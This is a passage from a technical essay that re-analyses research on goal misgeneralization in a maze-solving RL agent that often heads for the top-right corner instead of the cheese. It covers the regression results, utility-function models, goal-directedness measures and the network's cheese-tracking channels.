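The straight-line distances to the corner square and to the 5×5 region are nearly the same measurement, so how the regression divides the effect between them means little. The team kept the three features whose coefficients stayed clearly below zero. The −0.523 figure comes from Peli and Alex. Mini and colleagues print it as +0.523, which is almost certainly a misprint, because they also write that this coefficient did not change sign in any of 2,000 regressions.

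As a further check, the team ran regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. Peli and Alex report that the coefficients of the two distances to the cheese never changed sign, but that the coefficient of the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner changed sign a few times. Mini and colleagues write that none of the three ever changed sign. A few changes would not be alarming, since some subsets would have included the distance to the 5×5 region, which is nearly identical to the distance to the corner.

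Without the distance from the cheese to the corner, accuracy drops from 82.4 to 75.9 percent. It is 81.9 percent without the path distance to the cheese, 81.7 percent without the straight-line distance to the cheese, and 77.3 percent without either. Distance to the cheese clearly matters, but either measure alone provides most of the accuracy gained from using both.

The evidence for a separate effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is a difference of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy, or about 37 mazes out of 5,239. When Peli and Alex repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this feature out did not reduce accuracy, though their other results held up. They describe their belief in this influence as weak, and Turner wished that the first write-up had not made it a headline result. Mini and colleagues still conclude in the main text of the later paper that visual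 proximity to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but they are more cautious in the appendix. The caution is right because the effect disappeared in a second sample of the same size.

Peli and Alex point out a different problem with path distance. On a longer route, more random moves have to go right. Suppose the mouse has a 2 percent chance at every step of leaving the route for good. Even if it always turned toward the cheese at the decision square, it would reach cheese ten steps away 82 percent of the time and cheese thirty steps away 55 percent of the time. Some of the path-distance effect could therefore come from accumulated mistakes. Looking at the probability of the first move toward the cheese could rule this out, but the team did that only in mazes they had edited by hand.

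### The distance to the corner

The team distrusted features whose regression coefficients changed sign. This rule can also discard real influences, because a feature's correlations with other features may hide its effect until the regression includes those other features.

The path distance from the cheese to the corner square seems to be a case of this. Its coefficient is negative when it is used alone, but was +1.099 when Peli and Alex added it to the three main features. Adding it raised accuracy from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, as high as with all six features. Peli and Alex advise against interpreting such additions, partly because they found no intuitive mechanism behind them.

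The geometry of the maze suggests an explanation for the positive coefficient on the number of steps from the cheese to the corner. Since the maze has no loops, this route always passes through the decision square, so its length is the number of steps from the cheese to the decision square plus the number from there to the corner. The regression already includes the first number, so only the second adds information. The positive coefficient then means that the mouse is more likely to take the cheese when the decision square is farther from the corner.

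Mini and colleagues reported a similar result in the first online write-up, where they used four features to predict 83.3 percent of outcomes correctly, against a baseline of 69.1 percent. The fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, had a coefficient of +1.326. The team had expected a negative coefficient, because a choice made far from the corner is less like the choices that training reinforced, and wrote that the result confused them. A reader suggested that the farther the mouse has to go to reach the top right, the less likely it is to go there, and so the more likely it is to take the cheese.

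Peli and Alex later decided that this fourth feature was a statistical artifact. The reader's explanation looks better. Two different measures of the distance to the corner both get positive coefficients once the regression accounts for where the cheese is. When Peli and Alex included both measures, the coefficient of the path measure fell to 0.038 and accuracy rose only to 84.5 percent, as expected if the two carry mostly the same information. They had been distrustful partly because such gains were smaller in combination than the sum of the separate gains.

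This affects the comparison between the two descriptions of the agent. A mouse that trades off two destinations should respond to its distance from each, but the three-feature regression leaves out the distance to the corner. It therefore makes the mouse's behavior look less like a trade-off than it probably is. The cheese's location still has an effect when the path distance to the corner is included. In that four-feature regression, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has a coefficient of −2.181, the largest of the four in magnitude.

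### Why cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more

This large effect fits the context-dependent description, which says that training tied the agent's response to cheese to the top-right region. Peli and Alex add that in nearly all the training mazes with a decision square, that square was probably also inside the 5×5 region, so the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner only when it was close to both. They had not formally checked this.

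One reader was surprised that the cheese's position mattered so much, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters to every part of the picture. Turner replied that the same reasoning would make it surprising that the mouse heads for the top right at all. The layer after the convolutions gives each place in the final grids its own weights, so the architecture allows the network to respond more strongly to cheese in one part of the picture than in another.

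Maze size, which was not among the eleven features, could account for some of the effect. A contributor to the discussion, who plotted the mouse's success against the position of the cheese, noted that cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze. If the mouse behaves differently in large mazes, for example by getting lost more often, some of that difference would appear in the regression as an effect of the distance between the cheese and the corner. Repeating the regression separately for each maze size would show how much of the effect remains.

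### Mazes edited by hand

Editing a maze is a more direct test than a regression because the experimenter can change one distance without changing the others. Peli and Alex redrew walls to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This reliably lowered the probability of moving toward the cheese. They looked at the first move from the decision square, so random mistakes accumulating along the route cannot explain the result. This is the best evidence that path distance affects the choice itself.

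Peli and Alex had extensive experience with edits that changed the distance from the cheese to the corner, and these changed the mouse's behavior in the expected direction. Changing only the straight-line distance to the cheese was harder, because moving the cheese closer without shortening the route or changing its distance from the corner requires redesigning much of the maze. They made few such edits and describe the results as mixed, so the separate effect of straight-line distance remains about as doubtful as it was after the second batch of mazes.

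Mini and colleagues illustrate the importance of the corner with two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a detour of four squares to get the cheese on its way to the top-right corner. In the other, the cheese is only two squares away, near the bottom-left corner where the mouse starts, and the mouse ignores it. The straight-line distance is also shorter in the second maze, at 2 squares rather than about 2.8. Neither distance can explain why the mouse takes the cheese that is farther away.

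A preference for the nearer destination cannot explain it either. The mouse that ignores the cheese is at the start of the maze, about as far from the corner as it can be, and the four-feature regressions suggest that a distant corner should make the cheese more attractive. The pair is therefore hard to explain by the number of steps to each destination alone. But it is only one pair, which the team chose to illustrate a point, and the two mazes differ in more than the position of the cheese. Moving the cheese within a single maze would be a cleaner comparison.

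### The same regression on thirteen networks

Mini and colleagues also ran the three-feature regression on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, using about 550 mazes for each. The first column of the table gives the width of the top-right region where the cheese appeared during training.

| Size | Straight line, cheese to corner | Path, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese |
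|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | +0.150 |
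| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The coefficients for the distance from the cheese to the corner and for the path distance to the cheese are both clearly negative in all thirteen networks. This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from something that all thirteen sets of mazes have in common, such as the link between maze size and how far the cheese can be from the corner.

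The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese is much less consistent. It lies between −0.12 and +0.15 in seven of the networks and is most negative in the size-5 network. That network was the first one the team looked at, so they had not picked it for this reason. But anyone who studied only the size-5 network would overestimate how much straight-line distance matters in general.

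A coefficient of exactly zero does not prove that straight-line distance has no influence on that network, because L1 regularization often keeps one of two nearly interchangeable features and sets the other to zero. The individual coefficients are also uncertain, as the size-5 row shows. With about 550 mazes, the coefficients for path and straight-line distance are −0.348 and −0.745, whereas the full data set gave −0.577 and −0.516 for the same network.

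The table also gives mild evidence against the training-history explanation. If cheese near the corner attracts the mouse because training put it there, one might expect the effect to weaken as the training region grows. The table shows no such trend, with a coefficient of −1.935 at size 3 and −1.726 at size 15. The evidence is only mild because Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients, and because a wider region might move the point at which the mouse loses interest without making the decline less steep. Still, an explanation based on maze size would predict an effect in every network regardless of its training region, and the table does show an effect in all of them.

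### Mazes where the mouse reaches neither

The regressions divide the runs by whether the mouse got the cheese. In some of the runs where it did not, the mouse ended up somewhere other than the corner. In the maze built from seed 0, for example, it settles on the right-hand side, far below the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues found several mazes like this, so they stopped describing the agent's goals as just the cheese and the corner, although they still think it has some kind of top-right goal.

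The network has no memory, so the mouse settles only where the network's most probable moves are to stay put or to step away and come back. That place might be a destination in its own right, or it might be a spot where walls block both a tendency to go up and a tendency to go right, and the network does not take the detour around them.

Mini and colleagues also observed that the mouse is more drawn to the top right of the maze when a path leads all the way to the extreme corner. A description that treats the attraction to the corner as fixed would miss this effect of the maze's layout, even if it allowed the attraction to cheese to vary.

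These cases also complicate the regression results. If large mazes contain more places where the mouse gets stuck, the mouse would fail to get the cheese more often when the cheese is far from the corner, even if it never preferred the corner to the cheese. A regression with three outcomes (cheese, corner and neither) could separate a change in preference from a change in how often the mouse gets stuck.

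### What a choice at one square can reveal

Mini and colleagues treat the successful predictions as evidence that the network pursues context-dependent goals, since a randomly chosen goal would be unpredictable. Their success rules out random choice but not a fixed trade-off between cheese and corner, which would also make the mouse's behavior predictable from distances. The strongest evidence against such a trade-off is that the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner affects whether the mouse turns toward the cheese. Peli and Alex argue that effects like this rule out simple utility functions with discounting, though they allow that a more sophisticated function might explain them.

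Correlations also do not distinguish a mouse that is less attracted to distant cheese from one that is worse at finding the way to it, because both would produce the same regression coefficients. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a project from the ARENA training program, makes the second explanation plausible. It identifies channels that indicate the way to the cheese when the cheese is in the top-right 5×5 region, but often indicate the way to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. A network with this fault could turn away from distant cheese because it failed to find the route, even if it still favored cheese over the corner just as strongly.

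Each maze also contributes only one decision square. As Peli and Alex note, data from that square cannot show whether the agent has the same goal throughout a run. A mouse whose priorities changed as it moved could make the same choices there as a mouse with one complicated but constant set of priorities.

To look for such changes, the team placed the mouse on every open square of a maze in turn and drew an arrow for the network's preferred direction at each. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. In one of these maps, the arrows lead to the corner from a square only three squares above the cheese. A fixed trade-off could produce that preference, so it is not inconsistent by itself. The preferences would be inconsistent if the arrows led the mouse toward the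 cheese from one square and then turned it back toward the corner when the cheese was closer and the corner farther away.

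## Whether a single utility function fits the agent's choices

A utility function is one way to make the one-objective description precise. It gives each outcome a number, and the mouse is supposed to make the moves that lead to the highest total. If the description is right, the same function should predict the mouse's moves in every maze.

### A fixed value for each destination

The simplest utility function gives the cheese a fixed value R and the corner a fixed value V. Each step of delay multiplies a value by a discount factor g, slightly below 1. At a decision square *c* steps from the cheese and *t* steps from the corner, the mouse takes the cheese when

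R × g^c > V × g^t.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

c < t + ln(R/V) / ln(1/g).

The last term is the number of extra steps the mouse will walk to get the cheese instead of the corner. If *R* = *V* = 10 and *g* = 0.99, that number is zero and the mouse goes to whichever destination is fewer steps away. With *c* = 6 and *t* = 10, the cheese is worth about 9.41 and the corner about 9.04, so the mouse takes the cheese. The calculation does not use straight-line distance.

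Training used a discount factor of 0.999, which would make the mouse much less sensitive to distance. If the cheese is worth 5 percent more than the corner, the mouse will walk about 5 extra steps for it when g = 0.99, but about 49 when g = 0.999. A mouse with the training discount factor would take the cheese in nearly every maze or almost none, unless it valued the two destinations almost equally.

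The real mouse's moves are partly random, so the model should predict a probability instead of a certain choice, but that probability should be almost the same for any two decision squares with the same *c* and *t*. The model correctly predicts that a longer route to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to take it. It also predicts that a more distant corner makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese, but Peli and Alex regard the apparent evidence for that effect as a statistical artifact. The model fails because cheese attracts the mouse more when the cheese is closer to the corner in a straight line, an effect that remained in the regression that controlled for both step counts. An effect of straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese would also count against the model, but it disappeared in the second batch of mazes, so the argument should not depend on it.

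### Giving value to being near the corner

Peli and Alex suggest a more elaborate utility function that might still fit the agent's choices. On each turn, the mouse gets some value for being near the corner, plus a constant amount if it is on the cheese's square. It discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode, so it expects to stay on the cheese indefinitely and collect both kinds of value.

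For example, suppose being near the corner is worth 1/(1 + *d*) per turn, where *d* is the straight-line distance to the corner. Suppose also that the cheese adds 0.5 per turn and g = 0.9. Two invented 11×11 mazes have the same decision square, six columns to the left of the corner and four rows below it. The route to the corner goes up and then right, which takes ten steps. The cheese is four squares to the right of the decision square in the first maze and four squares below it in the second. The table gives the total discounted value of going to each destination and staying there, including the value collected on the way.

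| Maze | Steps to cheese | Straight line, cheese to corner | Value of cheese | Value of corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4.5 | 4.84 | 4.57 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 4.14 | 4.57 |
| First, with a longer route | 8 | 4.5 | 3.51 | 4.57 |

The mouse takes the cheese in the first maze and goes to the corner in the second, although the step counts are the same. It also goes to the corner if a wall lengthens the route in the first maze from four steps to eight. This utility function therefore reproduces the two effects that Peli and Alex consider well established. It does not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese just because the cheese looks close, but the evidence for that effect is weak.

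The fit depends on assuming that the mouse doesn't know the episode ends at the cheese. If it knew, the cheese in the first maze would be worth only 0.81, because the mouse would lose all the later turns near the corner. The network never received an image from after the mouse reached the cheese, which makes the assumption less strange.

A harder case is the mouse that Mini and colleagues saw ignore cheese two squares from its starting point. Suppose this happens in an 11×11 maze with the corner twenty steps away. With the numbers above, the cheese is worth 4.70 and the corner 2.04, so the mouse should take the cheese. Changing the value of the cheese does not help, because the first maze requires the cheese to add at least 0.46 per turn and this one requires less than 0.18.

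With gentler discounting (g = 0.99), the function gives the right choice in all three mazes if the cheese adds between 0.774 and 0.786 per turn. A single utility function can therefore produce the observed pattern, but it needs careful tuning even for three mazes, and thousands of real mazes would restrict it much more. Peli and Alex were somewhat skeptical that such functions would hold up once someone worked out their predictions, though they thought the idea deserved a fair chance.

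### Priorities that change along the way

Peli and Alex also weakly suspect that the mouse is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities within a maze change as it moves. An agent that values only the cheese and the corner, each by a fixed amount, cannot behave like this. Each step from the decision square toward the cheese reduces *c* by one and increases *t* by one, which multiplies the ratio of the cheese's discounted value to the corner's by 1/g². Such a mouse therefore has more reason to continue toward the cheese after each step. In the example with R = V = 10, the discounted values are 9.41 for the cheese and 9.04 for the corner at the decision square, and 9.70 and 8.78 three steps later.

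This predicts the pattern of arrows on maps that show the network's preferred direction at every square. Along the route between the cheese and the corner, the preference should change at one point at most, with the arrows on either side pointing away from it. If the arrows point toward each other anywhere along the route, the mouse is turning back from a destination it was approaching. The choice at the decision square is only one arrow, so it cannot reveal such a reversal.

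In the maze from seed 59,195, the mouse gets to three squares above the cheese and then continues to the corner. Mini and colleagues describe this as an apparent conflict between a cheese shard and a corner shard, but a fixed trade-off could still explain this choice. If the cheese were three steps away, the corner were fifteen steps away and g = 0.99, a mouse that valued the corner at least 13 percent more than the cheese would go to the corner.

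The maze is more informative when combined with others. If the corner is worth 13 percent more, the mouse should take cheese only when it is at least twelve steps nearer than the corner. In another maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. Under the same values, that detour makes sense only if the corner is more than sixteen steps from the turn-off. Each maze narrows the range of possible values, and a fixed trade-off fails if no values fit the mouse's choices in all the mazes.

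Opposite moves cancel out on the maps, so a very short arrow could mean that the mouse will almost certainly stay put or that it is equally likely to go either way. Even a clear reversal would rule out only those utility functions that value just the cheese and the corner. A defender of a single objective could say that the mouse also values the square where the arrows meet. Peli and Alex think that no reasonable utility function describes the mouse perfectly, so for them the question is which description approximates it best.

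### One goal pursued with limited skill

The regressions could not rule out limited skill as the cause of the distance effects. Suppose the mouse's only goal is the cheese, but it is bad at noticing cheese in unfamiliar places or finding long routes. Suppose also that when it fails, it heads for the top right corner, where the cheese was in training. It would then get nearby cheese more often than distant cheese, and cheese near that corner more often than cheese elsewhere.

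The network's architecture makes this plausible. Mini and colleagues point out that convolutional layers pass information only between neighboring grid positions. Information about the cheese may need several layers to reach the part of the grid that represents the mouse, and tracing a winding corridor could take more layers than the network has.

In the discussion below Peli and Alex's analysis, a reader objected that the network might be too weak to support conclusions about how smarter agents make decisions. Turner replied that the network got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and that one with a quarter as many channels in each layer did too. This shows that the network was large enough for the training mazes, but not that it can find a route to cheese in the bottom left, which training never required. Turner also remarked that search is awkward to represent in deep convolutional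 networks, which if anything supports the reader's objection.

Distance effects occur even in agents with one explicit goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell steadily as the distance to the goal grew to about twenty steps. Grid size and wall density accounted for much of this decline, and distance itself mattered mainly in the larger grids. Maze size could also account for some of the distance effects in the cheese maze.

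Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its apparent beliefs about the grid. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. This figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs, because even an arbitrary wrong map would make some bad moves look good. The method would still be useful for studying the mouse. If the network's activations contained both the cheese's position and the route to it, and the mouse still turned away, poor perception and poor route-finding would be much less likely explanations.

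A behavioral test could also help separate weak pursuit from weak skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with these abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if it often fails. To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested language models on parts of a task separately. For example, every model measured a block's height more times when that was the whole task than when it also had to build a tower from the blocks. Most of the models did not build the best possible tower, so they were not just skipping measurements they didn't need.

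For the mouse, the equivalent would be to wall off the route to the corner while leaving the route to the cheese and its side passages unchanged. Suppose a random mouse gets the cheese in 10 percent of mazes, and the real mouse gets it in 70 percent normally and 90 percent when the corner is walled off. The real mouse's score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so it often leaves cheese it could have reached. If it instead gets the cheese in only 75 percent of the mazes with the corner walled off, the score is about 0.92, and lack of skill accounts for most of the failures.

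A mouse that reached the cheese in the altered mazes would clearly have the skill. Failure would be weaker evidence, since a mouse that still preferred the top right might go to a dead end near that corner. Everitt and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because it assumes an agent needs less motivation for part of a task than for the whole.

Poor route-finding does not easily explain the case where the mouse ignores cheese two squares away, since the route is so short. Poor perception could still explain it if the network barely detects cheese near the bottom left.

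### Some reward function fits any behavior

Every policy is optimal for some reward function. Suppose the mouse receives a reward of 1 whenever it makes the move to which the network assigns the highest probability in its current position, and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always makes the most probable move is then optimal, whatever those moves are. For a policy with random moves, a reward of zero everywhere works, because every policy is then equally good. Neither reward function predicts anything about a new maze unless someone already knows what the network will do there.

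*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to avoid this. One is to define the utility function over outcomes, such as which square the mouse reaches, rather than over moves. The other is to penalize complicated utility functions. The first is not enough for the maze, because anyone can add another valuable square wherever the mouse stops. The function also has to apply to new mazes without further additions.

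The dispute is therefore about simplicity and prediction. Peli and Alex think that even if the mouse turns out to be dynamically consistent, its utility function might be an odd mixture of maze properties, and several influences tied to past reinforcement might describe the same behavior more compactly. The utility function that includes a value for being near the corner partly answers this point, because it has only a few adjustable numbers.

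More data of the same kind may not settle the matter. Langosco and colleagues note that two reward functions can make the same behavior optimal in every situation an agent has met, but different behavior optimal elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on predicting an agent in new environments from its behavior alone, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. Experimenters who can build mazes have an advantage because they can look for mazes in which the remaining candidate functions imply different choices.

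### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization depends on whether an agent with a goal or a device, a fixed rule, better explains the mouse's path. For a path τ, they calculate two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over devices *d* of p(τ | *d*) × η(*d*).

The weights η represent how plausible each reward or device is before anyone sees the path. The policy counts as pursuing a goal if p_agent exceeds p_device on average over its paths.

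The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which used a grid with four colored balloons. The paper models an agent as heading for one balloon by the best route, with occasional mistakes, and a device as reacting only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. Each explanation's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the path, so lower is better. For a path straight to a balloon, the agent explanation scored 11.3 and the device explanation 18.2. For a path that went in circles, they scored 37.5 and 18.0 respectively.

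One test by Orseau and colleagues, in which the path headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, is close to the question about the mouse. An agent with a single goal scored 92.1 and the device scored 64.5, where lower is better, which makes the device explanation about a trillion times more probable. When the agent was allowed to change goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, its score improved to 30.3. A method that considers only fixed goals can therefore misclassify an agent with changing goals as a device with no goals.

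Langosco and colleagues left out the option to change goals, so their version would probably penalize a mouse that changed its destination during a run, but it would not penalize one that went to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. The calculation applies to each path separately, and each path would fit some destination well. The mouse would count as an agent in both mazes, and the definition doesn't require the inferred goals to be the same.

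The definition may also be too broad in mazes without loops, because any path there that never doubles back is the shortest route to wherever it ends. If every open square is a possible goal, a mouse that follows its habits into a dead end and stops looks like one that wanted to get there. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the possible objectives and to do the calculation in large environments.

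### Scores for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score for how well a utility function predicts behavior. For a given utility function, they consider policies that make an action more probable the more valuable it is. In a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β controls how strongly value affects the choice. The score is

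MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/number of actions)].

This score is the improvement over guessing at random, using the best β. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between going toward and away from cheese. The score is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the mouse always goes toward the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80 percent of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random.

A hypothetical mouse takes the cheese 90 percent of the time when the cheese is near the corner and 10 percent of the time when it is far away, and the two kinds of maze are equally common. A utility function that values cheese more than the corner, regardless of the cheese's location, must make the same prediction in every maze. Its best prediction is 50 percent, which gives the mouse a score of 0. A function that values cheese more than the corner only when the cheese is near the corner predicts 90 and 10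 percent, which gives a score of 0.37. The same mouse appears to have no goal or a fairly strong one, depending on whether the utility function can refer to the cheese's location. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues use the highest score among the functions under consideration, so the result depends largely on the choice of functions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize both behavioral and internal measures on similar grounds. They ask, for instance, whether an agent that wants cheese with olives, but not cheese alone, wants cheese. The equivalent question for the mouse is whether wanting cheese only near the corner counts as wanting cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property that researchers can measure, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

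That conclusion still allows formal models to be compared by how well they predict behavior. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score applies only to the situations used to calculate it, and they suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would keep predicting behavior when those situations change. For the mouse, one could fit a utility function and a context-dependent model on mazes with the cheese in one part of the board, then compare their predictions in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

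## Where the network represents the cheese and the corner

The network's activations may help show whether a mouse that walks away from the cheese failed to detect it, failed to find a route to it, or was more strongly drawn to another location.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues focused on one layer of the size-5 network, just after the eighth of its fifteen convolutional layers. Each of the layer's 128 channels is a 16×16 grid covering a board of 25×25 squares, so each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide.

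Peli Grietzer looked through these channels with a tool that updated the activations whenever someone moved the cheese. In channel 55, the activations were positive at the cheese, usually about 0.6, and slightly negative elsewhere. When the cheese moved left, the positive patch moved left too. Grietzer then set the channel to zero and compared the mouse's preferred moves before and after in dozens of mazes. The mouse pursued the cheese slightly but reliably less, and nothing else seemed to change.

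Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels and found eleven that follow the cheese in this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They chose these channels by eye, so they could easily have missed one that responds to cheese faintly or in a less recognizable pattern.

Because each convolutional layer passes information only between neighboring positions, cheese in the top left affects only part of each grid at this depth. The positive patch in channel 55 is therefore more like a marker of the cheese's location than a route to it. If the network works out routes across a large maze, it must do much of that work in later layers.

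### Swapping in activations from another maze

A channel that seems to mark the cheese might also carry information about the walls, or the network might not use it at all. Mini and colleagues tested for both by resampling, or replacing some of the network's activations with those from a different maze. If the eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only by representing the cheese's position, activations from any maze with the cheese in the same position should work equally well.

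The test has four steps:

1. Generate a second maze with different walls but with the cheese in the same position in the picture.
2. Run the network on the second maze and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze as far as the chosen layer, then overwrite the eleven channels with the saved activations and leave the other 117 alone.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its action probabilities with the usual ones.

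The researchers then repeated the test with activations from mazes where the cheese was in a different position. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move at the decision square changed in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same position and in 40 percent when the position differed. Later layers therefore use these channels to locate the cheese.

Mini and colleagues take the 11 percent as a sign that the channels also have a weak effect through something other than the cheese's position. They give no matching figure for other channels, so the strength of this effect is hard to judge. Replacing any eleven channels might change some close decisions.

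Even if these channels locate the cheese, many replacements should make no difference, which may explain why the figure is only 40 percent. The old and new positions may lie along the same branch of the maze, or the mouse may ignore cheese in both.

In individual mazes, the effect depended on where the cheese had been in the other maze. When the activations came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse headed for that spot as if the cheese were there. If the cheese had been in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from that corner.

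These examples don't show whether the later layers discount cheese at the bottom of the board or the channels mark it more faintly. Setting the activations by hand keeps the signal equally strong everywhere, but the team's impression was that this also redirects the mouse less reliably toward the bottom. This suggests at least part of the discounting happens in the later layers.

### Small averages over whole mazes

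The evidence was weaker when Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares in each of 30 mazes, instead of looking only at the decision square. They also ran the test on eleven channels picked at random from the other 117.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same position | Cheese in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
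| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position in the other maze made a clear difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But if those channels affected behavior only through the cheese's position, the 0.88 percent should have been close to zero. It is higher than the figure for channels the team had no hypothesis about. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

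One explanation from Mini and colleagues is that they happened to pick channels with large effects in general. In the online write-up, they compare channel 55 with channel 52, which they chose at random. Replacing channel 55 changed the action probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same position and 0.31 percent with it elsewhere, while replacing channel 52 changed them by 0.06 percent in both cases. Picking channels with large effects could explain why 0.88 is higher than 0.60, but not why 0.88 is so far from zero.

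They also point out that an average doesn't show where the changes happen. Suppose replacing the activations shifts 80 percentage points of probability from one move to another at one square out of a hundred, and has no effect elsewhere. The average change is 0.8 percentage points, even if that square is where the mouse chooses between the cheese and the corner. Tiny changes at every square could produce the same average. One reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it, which would give less weight to changes in places the mouse never goes.

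The procedure may also have made the difference between the two conditions look too small. According to the paper, the team generated new mazes separately for each channel, so when the cheese was in a random position, the eleven channels could have marked eleven different places. These conflicting signals might partly cancel out and redirect the mouse less strongly than eleven channels marking the same false position.

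The decision-square test is the better guide to the mouse's choices, because the mouse has only one sensible move from most other squares. The two tests support the claim that these channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, but they don't show that the channels carry only that.

### Cheese that the network detects but ignores

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tests whether the network still represents cheese that the mouse ignores. The study used 15×15 mazes with no inner walls and covered every combination of mouse and cheese positions. It trained a probe at each of several layers, which is a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's activations whether the maze contains cheese.

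The study's author expected probes on the later layers to fail when the mouse was far from the cheese, but they were almost perfectly accurate at nearly every layer, and still about 90 percent accurate at the layer that produces the action probabilities. A probe needed only one activation from the layer with the eleven cheese-tracking channels, compared with more than 100 and more than 50 from two earlier layers.

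The cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves only when the mouse was fairly close to it. As the mouse moved away diagonally, adding cheese changed the early layers' activations by about the same amount at every distance. In the later layers, the change was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and much smaller once the mouse was about four squares away.

This counts against the idea that the mouse ignores distant cheese because the network cannot detect it. Poor route-finding is also a less likely explanation, since a maze without inner walls has no winding corridors. The result is consistent with the cheese's influence weakening with distance, but a fixed objective with steep discounting would also make distant cheese matter less.

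A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, and the study did not edit activations to check whether the network uses it. Empty mazes are also very different from the ones used in training, so the mouse may behave differently in them for other reasons.

Another set of probes estimated the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. In the layer with the cheese-tracking channels, a probe with access to 10,000 activations accounted for 98 percent of the variation in that distance. This does not show that the network tracks straight-line distance rather than path distance, because the two are closely related when there are no inner walls.

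### The missing map of the corner

The team did not report a set of channels that track the corner the way these eleven track the cheese. It found a way to influence corner-seeking by comparing the whole layer's activations in two versions of a maze, one with a path to the extreme top right. Adding the difference to later activations draws the mouse toward the corner. Turner found this difference only after earlier searches for anything comparable to the cheese had failed. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the top right, but they do not identify where.

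The cheese moves from maze to maze, so the network has to locate it each time, but it may not need to represent the corner. A tendency to go up and to the right could be built into the weights of the final layers without any activation representing a destination. Smaller mazes sit in the middle of the picture with wall around them, so the corner's position varies with maze size, but this tendency would still lead toward the corner in many of them.

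The empty mazes provide some support for this. When they had no cheese, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that the network clearly preferred the top right only near the other edges and corners. In the middle of the board, its preferred directions looked arbitrary. A network with a fixed goal of reaching the corner should have headed there from the middle too, unless the missing walls disrupted its behavior.

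The search did not find enough evidence to establish either description of the agent. If the agent had a single objective, some part of the network would have to weigh the cheese against the corner, and the team did not identify one. The context-dependent description predicts at least two influences, but the team located specific channels for only one of them.

### What eleven similar channels imply

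Mini and colleagues found that moving the real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven cheese channels does, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. They describe the network's representation of the cheese as redundant and distributed. In the online write-up, the team says it did not yet understand in depth how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

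We would expect redundant signals if training had strengthened many small influences separately. But an agent with a single objective also needs to know where the cheese is, and nothing in training would stop it from storing that information eleven times. A reader of the write-up similarly asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is.

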